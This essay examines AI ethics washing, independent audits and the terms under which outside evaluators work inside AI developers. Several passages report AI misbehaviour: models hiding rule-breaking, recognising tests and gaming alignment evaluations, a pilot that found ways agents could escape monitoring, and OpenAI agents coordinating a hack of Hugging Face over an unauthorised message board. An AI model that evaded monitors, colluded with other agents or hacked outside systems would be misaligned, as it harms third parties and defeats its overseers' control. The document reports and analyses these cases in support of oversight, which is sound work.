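The legal scholar Elettra Bietti used moral philosophy to examine corporate ethics in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) and, at greater length, in the journal special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021). She makes three moral arguments against corporate ethics, about its results, its quality as moral thinking and its effect on the public.

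Critical scholars argue that ethics work inside a company does little for society, because the company pays for it, limits it and makes the final decision. Apple barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances, and Microsoft's ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, which Bietti attributes to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd rather than to the company's ethics process.

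The evidence is more mixed than she suggests. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed did get products changed, and Amazon's engineers noticed the bias in the company's hiring software. But those changes did not alter the business model, as Bietti would predict. An in-house ethics team might well stop a bad hiring tool, but it would probably not call for antitrust action against its employer.

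Bietti argues that moral thinking has value of its own only when people are free to follow it where it leads. A company philosopher may be allowed to say that a facial recognition algorithm needs fixing, but not to ask whether the police should have it. Bietti objects to these limits, not to the motives of people who take such jobs, many of whom she thinks hope to do good. The limits matter less if the aim is a safe or fair product. An engineer who tests a car's brakes does a useful job without being free to question whether the world needs more cars. If Bietti is right, companies should perhaps stop calling such work ethics, but they should carry on doing it.

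Bietti's argument about the public applies even to honest and useful work. Facebook set up an Oversight Board of outside experts to rule on disputed posts. She accepts that the board may make Facebook's decisions more transparent, but fears that it draws attention to single posts and away from the News Feed algorithm, which Facebook can still design as it pleases. People may then regard a contested policy as settled and stop looking for alternatives. American constitutional law makes it hard for the government to regulate online speech, so the board may have been the best arrangement available. Bietti also gives little evidence about what the public came to believe. Google's council failed to reassure the public and brought the company a petition and a week of bad publicity.

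### Principles without consequences

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He considers them meaningless because they are so broad that a company can define them to suit its plans. The Montreal Declaration, for example, says that AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but data centres that serve people also add to the emissions that harm other animals. He calls the principles isolated because engineers learn little ethics at university and then join an industry that largely ignores it. In interviews at five companies developing AI, all the participants said that ethics was important but that their development practices took no account of it. He calls the principles toothless because nobody is penalised for breaking them, a complaint that fits with the experiment in which the ACM's code made no detectable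 difference to developers' choices.

Munn adds that codes do harm by using up money and expertise that could go to something better, but he gives no figures. Some of his own suggestions also came out of the work he wants to replace. He recommends model cards, datasheets and the internal audit procedure by Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. Laws also contain plenty of vague words, such as "reasonable", but judges give them meaning case by case, and codes of AI ethics have nobody to do that.

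*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) by Brent Mittelstadt argues that medicine also works from broad principles but has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim and owe their patients a fiduciary duty to put the patients' interests first. They also have a long professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this accountability by noting that a doctor can lose her licence and that ethics committees oversee the profession.

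Mittelstadt considers the codes unfinished, and lawmakers could supply part of what they lack by giving developers duties towards the people whose data they use or whose lives their systems affect. This would be more awkward than in medicine, where a doctor has a patient to put first. A company that sells hiring software has the employer as its client and may never deal with the applicants. Lawmakers would have to decide which of them the developer must serve when their interests conflict.

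### Ethics bashing

Bietti is also wary of "ethics bashing", the habit among her fellow critics of dismissing ethics altogether because companies have abused the word. Philip Alston, a human rights expert, joked at a conference in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Paul Nemitz, another critic, asked which of AI's problems society can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable, democratic law.

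Bietti objects that Nemitz's question treats law and morality as separate, although people write and interpret laws in light of their moral commitments. She also criticises those who mistake corporate publicity for moral reasoning, and those who present justice as an alternative to ethics. Anybody who says that a facial recognition system wrongs Black people is making a moral argument. In a later article, Munn illustrates the problem by declaring ethical principles useless and then recommending that people work on "AI justice".

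This seems right as philosophy, but Nemitz could accept it and still ask who should make and enforce the rules. Bietti ends up close to him anyway, since she holds that morality, properly understood, requires effective laws and robust external checks on AI systems, especially those that affect vulnerable people.

### Telling a serious ethics office from a symbolic one

If some corporate ethics is sincere, outsiders need a way to recognise it. The same problem arose with environmental claims. In 1986 the biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet, when the hotels really wanted to cut their laundry bills. Some business ethicists now call the AI equivalent "machinewashing", a term they use for misleading words, images and omissions, token gestures and covert lobbying.

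Campaigners and regulators learned to check green claims by testing what went into products and by inspecting workplaces. Claims about AI are harder to check, partly because a rejected job applicant cannot see a biased algorithm the way people can see an oil spill. A company can also change its software with an update, and outsiders often need its cooperation to look inside, although ProPublica tested Northpointe's scores without the company's help.

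Accusing an organisation of greenwashing usually implies deliberate deceit, which is hard to prove. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) avoid this problem by defining ethics washing by behaviour, as signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. They then ask how someone with no inside knowledge could tell whether a company's ethics office is merely symbolic.

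Biddle and colleagues assess ethics bodies by how much power they have. Borrowing from organisation theory, they say that an office has power if it deals with uncertainties that matter to the organisation, if it would be hard to replace, and if its work is so central that closing it would quickly disrupt everything else. Google's council fails this test because its members were unpaid, planned to meet four times a year and could only give advice. Several technology companies have closed their ethics teams with no apparent disruption, which Biddle and colleagues take as evidence that those teams were not central either.

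Biddle and colleagues suggest questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator could put to a company. Can the ethics office block a project, and has it ever done so? How large are its budget and staff compared with those of the research teams? Can the company fire the office's members, and may former employees criticise the company openly? Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer, so a refusal counts as evidence of ethics washing. They accept that this evidence can mislead, because a company that takes ethics seriously may also fail to reply.

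Even a powerful ethics office can be part of a deception. Biddle and colleagues describe offices that are too small for the company, relax their rules when a deadline is close, or use their power to cover up misconduct. The method also depends heavily on what companies disclose. If a company says its ethics office blocked five launches last year, someone has to see the records to verify this.

### From distrust to independent scrutiny

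A company that profits from a claim may still be telling the truth. The seller of hiring software in the opening example might have been right that its product treated women fairly. But the seller had an interest in the answer and controlled the evidence, so its word should not settle the matter, and better evidence is needed. To justify independent audits, one must also show that an outsider can test the claim, that the outsider does not share the company's interests, and that somebody will act on the result.

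The critics say much more about why companies need checking than about who would do it better. Munn, for example, wants auditing backed by lawsuits, fines or bans, but the procedure he cites is an internal audit, which measures a product against the same kind of company principles that he calls meaningless. Wagner asks for independent oversight, but only in one line.

The arguments also point to different remedies, and most of them could apply to audits too.

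| Argument | Remedy it supports | How it could apply to audits |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics stands in for law (Wagner) | Independent oversight alongside enforceable rights | A company could offer audits to head off a law |
| Industry accepts only mild rules (Ochigame) | Restrictions and bans | A compulsory bias test is a mild rule |
| Codes ask how to build, seldom whether (Greene and colleagues) | Wider debate about whether to build | An auditor may take the criteria from the code |
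| Companies take over critics' words (Green) | Collective action and political change | Companies can take over auditing in the same way |
| The company is the final judge (Bietti) | Effective laws and external checks | The company may decide what to do with the findings |
| Principles lack consequences (Munn) | Auditing, backed by penalties | An audit can also lack consequences |
| Firms signal without acting (Biddle and colleagues) | Questions and inspection by outsiders | A certificate can mislead as easily as a slogan |

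The most serious objection, raised by Ochigame and by Greene and colleagues, is that a successful audit can strengthen a system that should not be used at all. If an auditor finds that a bail algorithm predicts equally well for Black and white defendants, judges may rely on it with more confidence when they send people to jail. Anyone who thinks no algorithm should inform that decision will conclude that the audit made things worse. The satirical paper "A Mulching Proposal" makes the same point by putting an imaginary algorithm that turns old people into food through several standard audits and declaring it more ethical.

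This objection applies to narrow audits, but an auditor can ask broader questions. In Raji and colleagues' hypothetical case, the auditors conclude that software for detecting child abuse may have to be abandoned. However, somebody has to authorise the auditor to reach such a conclusion, and a company paying for reassurance has little reason to do so.

Laws still depend on checking. A city that bans police facial recognition mainly has to find out whether the police are using it, but a law against discriminatory hiring software cannot be enforced without testing the software, so the law and the audit depend on each other. Legislation is also open to the influence that the critics describe. According to Ochigame, Microsoft was lobbying for a law. Salomé Viljoen, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, argues that companies and their opponents fight over law much as they fight over ethics, and that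 existing law helped to create the industry's ethical crises.

Distrust of industry ethics is therefore a good reason to have someone the company does not control test any claim that can be tested, and to have someone outside the company decide what follows from the results. Whether the product should exist is a separate question, and auditors are poorly placed to settle it on the public's behalf.

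### Do the arguments apply to safety claims?

Most of the critics wrote before developers had safety frameworks, and their cases mainly concern surveillance, bail and discrimination. They did not ignore safety completely, since Greene and colleagues included OpenAI's statement about building safe artificial general intelligence among the seven they analysed.

Biddle and colleagues go further and explicitly include safety in their definition of ethics, which covers what risks are acceptable and what counts as "safe enough". They warn that a company that exaggerates how strictly it tests for safety can cause severe harm, such as false arrest, deportation or the loss of a job. None of their examples involves engineered pathogens or models that escape control, but they also cite a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements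 stopped them from raising concerns about advanced AI.

These arguments apply unevenly to AI safety frameworks. Bietti's point about the final judge applies almost unchanged, because OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Munn's complaint about vagueness is less apt, since a safety framework names particular dangers and the tests for them. The charge that companies never ask whether to build also needs some adjustment, because Anthropic promised to pause training under certain conditions, though it chose those conditions itself. Ochigame's argument fits California's SB 53 well, since the law is a mild rule that requires a framework but lets each developer fill in its own.

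Safety may give companies a better motive to test honestly than fairness does, because a biased hiring tool harms strangers, whereas a catastrophe would also harm the developer's own staff and shareholders. But this motive is weaker than it seems. A company that releases a model before its competitors collects most of the profit and shares the risk with everybody else, and managers who doubt the danger will not feel much of the motive. Companies may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a claim that a model is dangerously capable advertises a powerful product. An independent evaluator might find that the model is less dangerous than its developer suggests.

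The critics built their case on fairness, but the need for independent scrutiny is, if anything, greater for safety. The biggest difference is in the evidence available to the public. Safety tests largely have to take place before release, when outsiders cannot reach the model without the developer's permission, so the public has to rely more on the developer's word.

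## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model also decides how much else they can examine. Some evaluators get access only to the model, while others also get a desk, a company laptop and permission to question staff. The second group can reach conclusions that the first can't.

### What each kind of access can settle

If a developer claims that its model never tries to hide rule-breaking from the people who monitor it, the simplest check is to send the model requests and read its responses. METR could do this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and could also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The "railfree" version of the model presumably lacked the usual safeguards, which helps an evaluator because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.

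An evaluator who catches the model hiding something has shown that the claim is false, but one who catches nothing has learned much less, because she may not have tested the right situation or the model may have recognised the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation affected how they behaved. A model's written reasoning can reveal that awareness, but only while people can follow the reasoning. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. An evaluator can also decline to draw a conclusion, as Apollo did in February 2026 when it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's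 Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can examine its weights and the calculations it performs as it produces an answer. She can look for signs that the model is tracking something it does not mention, such as whether it is being observed. She can also retrain a copy to see how it behaves without its safeguards. These methods give her some chance of detecting a model that behaves well only when observed, although researchers can still interpret only part of what they find inside a large model.

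Training records reveal what the developer rewarded. If training rewarded answers that concealed a mistake, the evaluator has reason to expect concealment even if she has never seen it. Internal documents can reveal tests that the developer ran but left out of its public account. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

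A reviewer with this evidence can give more than an overall verdict. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged separately whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claims, and whether the claims were convincing overall. It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave some of the evidence out of the public report.

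Evaluators who rely on documents get answers only to the questions they think to ask. Interviews can reveal what they miss, such as a test that everyone on the team remembers going badly or a written procedure that nobody follows. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio. Evaluators still need to corroborate what employees say, and employees who fear for their jobs may say very little.

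An evaluator with several kinds of access can assess a company as well as its models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote the public version after the developers approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product releases, which makes sense if some of the most capable models are never released.

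### How much the auditor takes on trust

Auditors usually check a developer against evidence that the developer supplies. Miles Brundage and colleagues therefore rate audits by how far the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Brundage led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI before launching AVERI, the institute that promotes this scheme, in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

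The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 she sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 she makes still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4 she can rule out that the company has deceived her about anything that matters.

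If a developer sent its auditor a better-behaved version of the model than the one its own staff use, an auditor at AAL-1 would probably never find out. At AAL-2, she could compare her results with internal records and might notice a mismatch, but the company keeps those records too. At AAL-4, she would need a way to confirm, without the company's help, that she had tested the right model and that the company had told her about all its models.

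Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all developers of frontier models. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They also ask governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research and early trials for AAL-3 and AAL-4, because nobody can yet carry out audits at those levels, for technical and organisational reasons. For now, auditors cannot assure the public that they have not been deceived by a determined developer. They can only make deception harder by examining more kinds of evidence, which the company would have to falsify consistently.

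The length of an audit matters as well as its depth. Developers change their models and software all the time, so an evaluator who visits for three weeks can only say what was true during those weeks. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

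### A three-week pilot at OpenAI

METR sent one staff member to test part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, in a three-week exercise that METR described in March 2026. OpenAI held a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to CNA, each nonprofit sent one researcher. The two researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort and on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises.

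The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including ways agents could have escaped monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, as they could in some earlier evaluations. Readers of the summary therefore cannot learn from either organisation whether something important is missing. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

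### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

METR and Redwood staff also worked at OpenAI that summer on a separate investigation, into a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the hack over several days in July. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working under contract to METR, spent six days on the premises. They focused on events between 7 and 13 July. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, reported that OpenAI gave them two days at first and then invited them back twice.

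OpenAI had opened its records to the three investigators, but six days was too short for them to read the material. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned in their report that such agents have much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt added in August that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The investigators had more freedom than the pilot's researchers to discuss redactions. They stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises reporting by Reuters, OpenAI also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, though the researchers said its main conclusions survived. A right to disclose redactions does not help much with such edits, since a company can soften a sentence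 without redacting anything.

### Why developers hold things back

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express that cites people familiar with the negotiations. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

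It is reasonable to worry that outside evaluators could expose companies' confidential information. METR now has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Evaluators often most need the information that developers most want to hide from competitors. For example, a new training method may be a valuable trade secret and also the reason a model learned to deceive. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure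 agreement, or using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

Cryptography can also help. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation, which lets parties calculate a result without revealing their data to each other. The computation itself took just over a minute. Secure computation suits a fixed test with a numerical score, but it can't be used to interview engineers.

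Companies can also use confidentiality to control what evaluators say. In September, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Yet two of Reuters' sources said that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. One source said that Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October.

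Both companies disputed this account, at least in part. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. However, Reuters saw an existing contract that allowed a developer to bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine.

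### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees can use its internal systems on roughly the same footing as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This gives METR much more freedom than if Anthropic chose the interviewees.

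CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch article, instead lists these as information that Anthropic can ask METR to remove from its reports. The difference matters for METR's work because evaluators can still consider a document they have read, even if they may not quote it.

Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the hidden text. If METR objected, readers would at least know that a dispute existed and roughly what it was about.

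Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. The access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 on Brundage's scale, because METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models. But METR works on hardware that Anthropic issued and cannot see everything, so it could not rule out a serious deception.

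So far only METR has these terms, which belong to the top of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access but may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report, though Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic may want to see how newcomers handle its secrets before it gives them more rights, but until then it can stop them from publishing unwelcome findings.

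### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November. The four assessors have different tasks and different terms.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. Apollo will receive relevant code, data and training results, and can query intermediate versions of models. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed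 not to withhold material merely because it makes the company look bad.

OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive.

Apollo also accepted an unusual rule about what employees tell it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces Apollo's account of it. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it from other evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule may prevent Apollo from publishing gossip or misunderstandings as fact, but it lets OpenAI decide whether a damaging remark counts as evidence.

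OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's two planned reports, including evidence behind the conclusions. OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These publication terms are fairly close to METR's at Anthropic. The larger differences are in what the evaluators can look at and whom they can talk to.

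METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developer wants. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample intermediate versions of the model. It will also see the records of OpenAI's monitors and could use them to check whether the monitors missed anything. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

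Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models in the later stages of training. It can talk to researchers OpenAI has approved, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations plan about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model.

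Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use it to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like consultancy than audit. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

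OpenAI has described its redaction practice in general terms. In the table, the last-column entries for METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI are based on OpenAI's October statement about major redactions.

| Arrangement | Duration | Outside staff | Who chooses the interviewees | Who may redact | Can evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | 21 July to 11 August | Two | Not stated; access to some technical staff | OpenAI | Not independently |
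| METR at Anthropic | From October | Six | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Anthropic, in narrow categories | Yes, and METR may challenge them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Six | OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI | Yes, with their effect on conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Not stated | OpenAI | OpenAI | Major ones |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated; first phase covers one training run | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI | Major ones |
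| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI | Major ones |

### Altman's promise

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics compared that phrase with the November terms. Von Arx observed that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nathan Calvin, quoted in the newsletter, called the METR work extremely narrow but considered the projects a reasonable first step.

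Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. The company told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessment of safety controls but not for employee-like access, according to ITPro.

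The assessors say their access falls short of the promise, though a company can reasonably start with a limited trial, and the November terms improve on those of the July pilot, when evaluators could not disclose redactions. Transluce said its pilot did not offer employee-like access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In November, Apollo called its agreement an ambitious first step but said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. By 4 December its head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale feared that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo needs OpenAI's cooperation to finish the job, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem in public.

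### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated it.

According to Mediafax, OpenAI accused three researchers it had dismissed of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. The company denied that it dismisses employees for raising concerns. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board that they had acted within their duties and that the dismissals were frightening for those who remained. But the letter focused on the danger that the written reasoning of AI models will become too opaque for people to check. An OpenAI research manager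 replied in an internal note that he fully agreed with their recommendations. The part of the note that reached the press did not mention the alleged breach.

Both accounts may be partly right. OpenAI may have had a real rule about how to share sensitive material, and the researchers may have believed that their work with METR already permitted what they did. An outsider cannot judge this without knowing what the researchers sent and which procedure they were supposed to follow.

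The three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, in the same week as the dismissal, and wondering why they had to negotiate at all after the pledge. Korbak called it an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back.

The dismissals could also limit what evaluators learn, regardless of the contract terms. An OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list and wants to tell Apollo about a problem must expect Apollo to notify the company before they can discuss it. Even an approved employee might now hesitate over how much to say.

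## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Evaluators have reason to hesitate before criticising a company that can refuse to invite them back. If the company also pays them, a harsh report may lose them income as well as access. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies have long worked under this "auditee-pays" arrangement, in which the audited organisation chooses and pays its auditor.

### Why an auditor might keep quiet

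Suppose an auditor has found a fault in her client's product and is deciding whether to report it. Let p be the chance that reporting loses her the client, and V what the client is worth to her. Reporting then costs her p·V on average. If she stays silent, there is a chance q that somebody exposes the omission, which would cost her L in fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. An auditor who cared only about money would report the fault if

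p·V < q·L

For example, with invented figures, an auditor might see a 50 per cent chance (p = 0.5) of losing a client worth $2 million (V) if she reports a problem. If she stays silent, she sees a 5 per cent chance (q = 0.05) of exposure, which would cost her $10 million (L). The expected cost is $1 million for reporting and $500,000 for silence, so she keeps quiet, even though exposure would cost her five times what the client is worth.

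She would change her mind if p fell below 0.25, V fell below $1 million, q rose above 0.1 or L rose above $20 million. Suppose that V consists of $1.2 million in future audits, $600,000 in consultancy for the same client and $200,000 for the chance of a well-paid job there. Common reforms would then have these effects:

| Reform | Change in the example | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Does she report? |
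|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1m | $0.5m | No |
| Cooling-off period before she can join the client | V falls to $1.8m | $0.9m | $0.5m | No |
| Ban on selling the client other services | V falls to $1.4m | $0.7m | $0.5m | No |
| Pooled fund that guarantees her audit income | V falls to $0.8m | $0.4m | $0.5m | Yes |
| State assigns auditors to companies | p falls to 0.1 | $0.2m | $0.5m | Yes |
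| Somebody rechecks a fifth of her audits | q rises to 0.2 | $1m | $2m | Yes |
| Heavier penalties | L rises to $30m | $1m | $1.5m | Yes |

The model's answer depends on the starting figures, and the model leaves out a good deal. Most auditors care about honesty, and they can do things other than report a fault or stay silent, such as describe it in milder words or skip the test that might have found it. Skipping a test is especially hard to punish because nobody can show that the auditor hid something she never knew.

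The model still applies to a nonprofit that charges nothing, but V is then the value of continued access. An organisation that exists to study the newest AI models can't do its work if their developers shut it out. V may therefore be larger for a small nonprofit than for a consultancy with thousands of clients, and funding the nonprofit from another source would not reduce it.

### The Gujarat trial

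The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme looked strict on paper, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

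Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants in the control group later said they had paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably skipped measurements. Industry had also sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

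The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

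Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system, where 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a drop of 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems. Apparently the same firms reported more honestly when they had a stronger financial incentive to do so.

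Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off their electricity.

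Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A better-paid auditor could still take a bribe if no one checked the work. Checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency, and randomly assigned auditors would still skimp if the fee did not cover the work. The old system already certified auditors and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same plant, but false reports continued.

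### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Checking a reading was fairly easy in Gujarat, because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. For example, an auditor with the same job applications can repeat a test of hiring software. The risk that people lose control of an AI system is much harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring it, and that good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to game them. If two evaluators disagree about such a risk, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them, if either, softened a finding.

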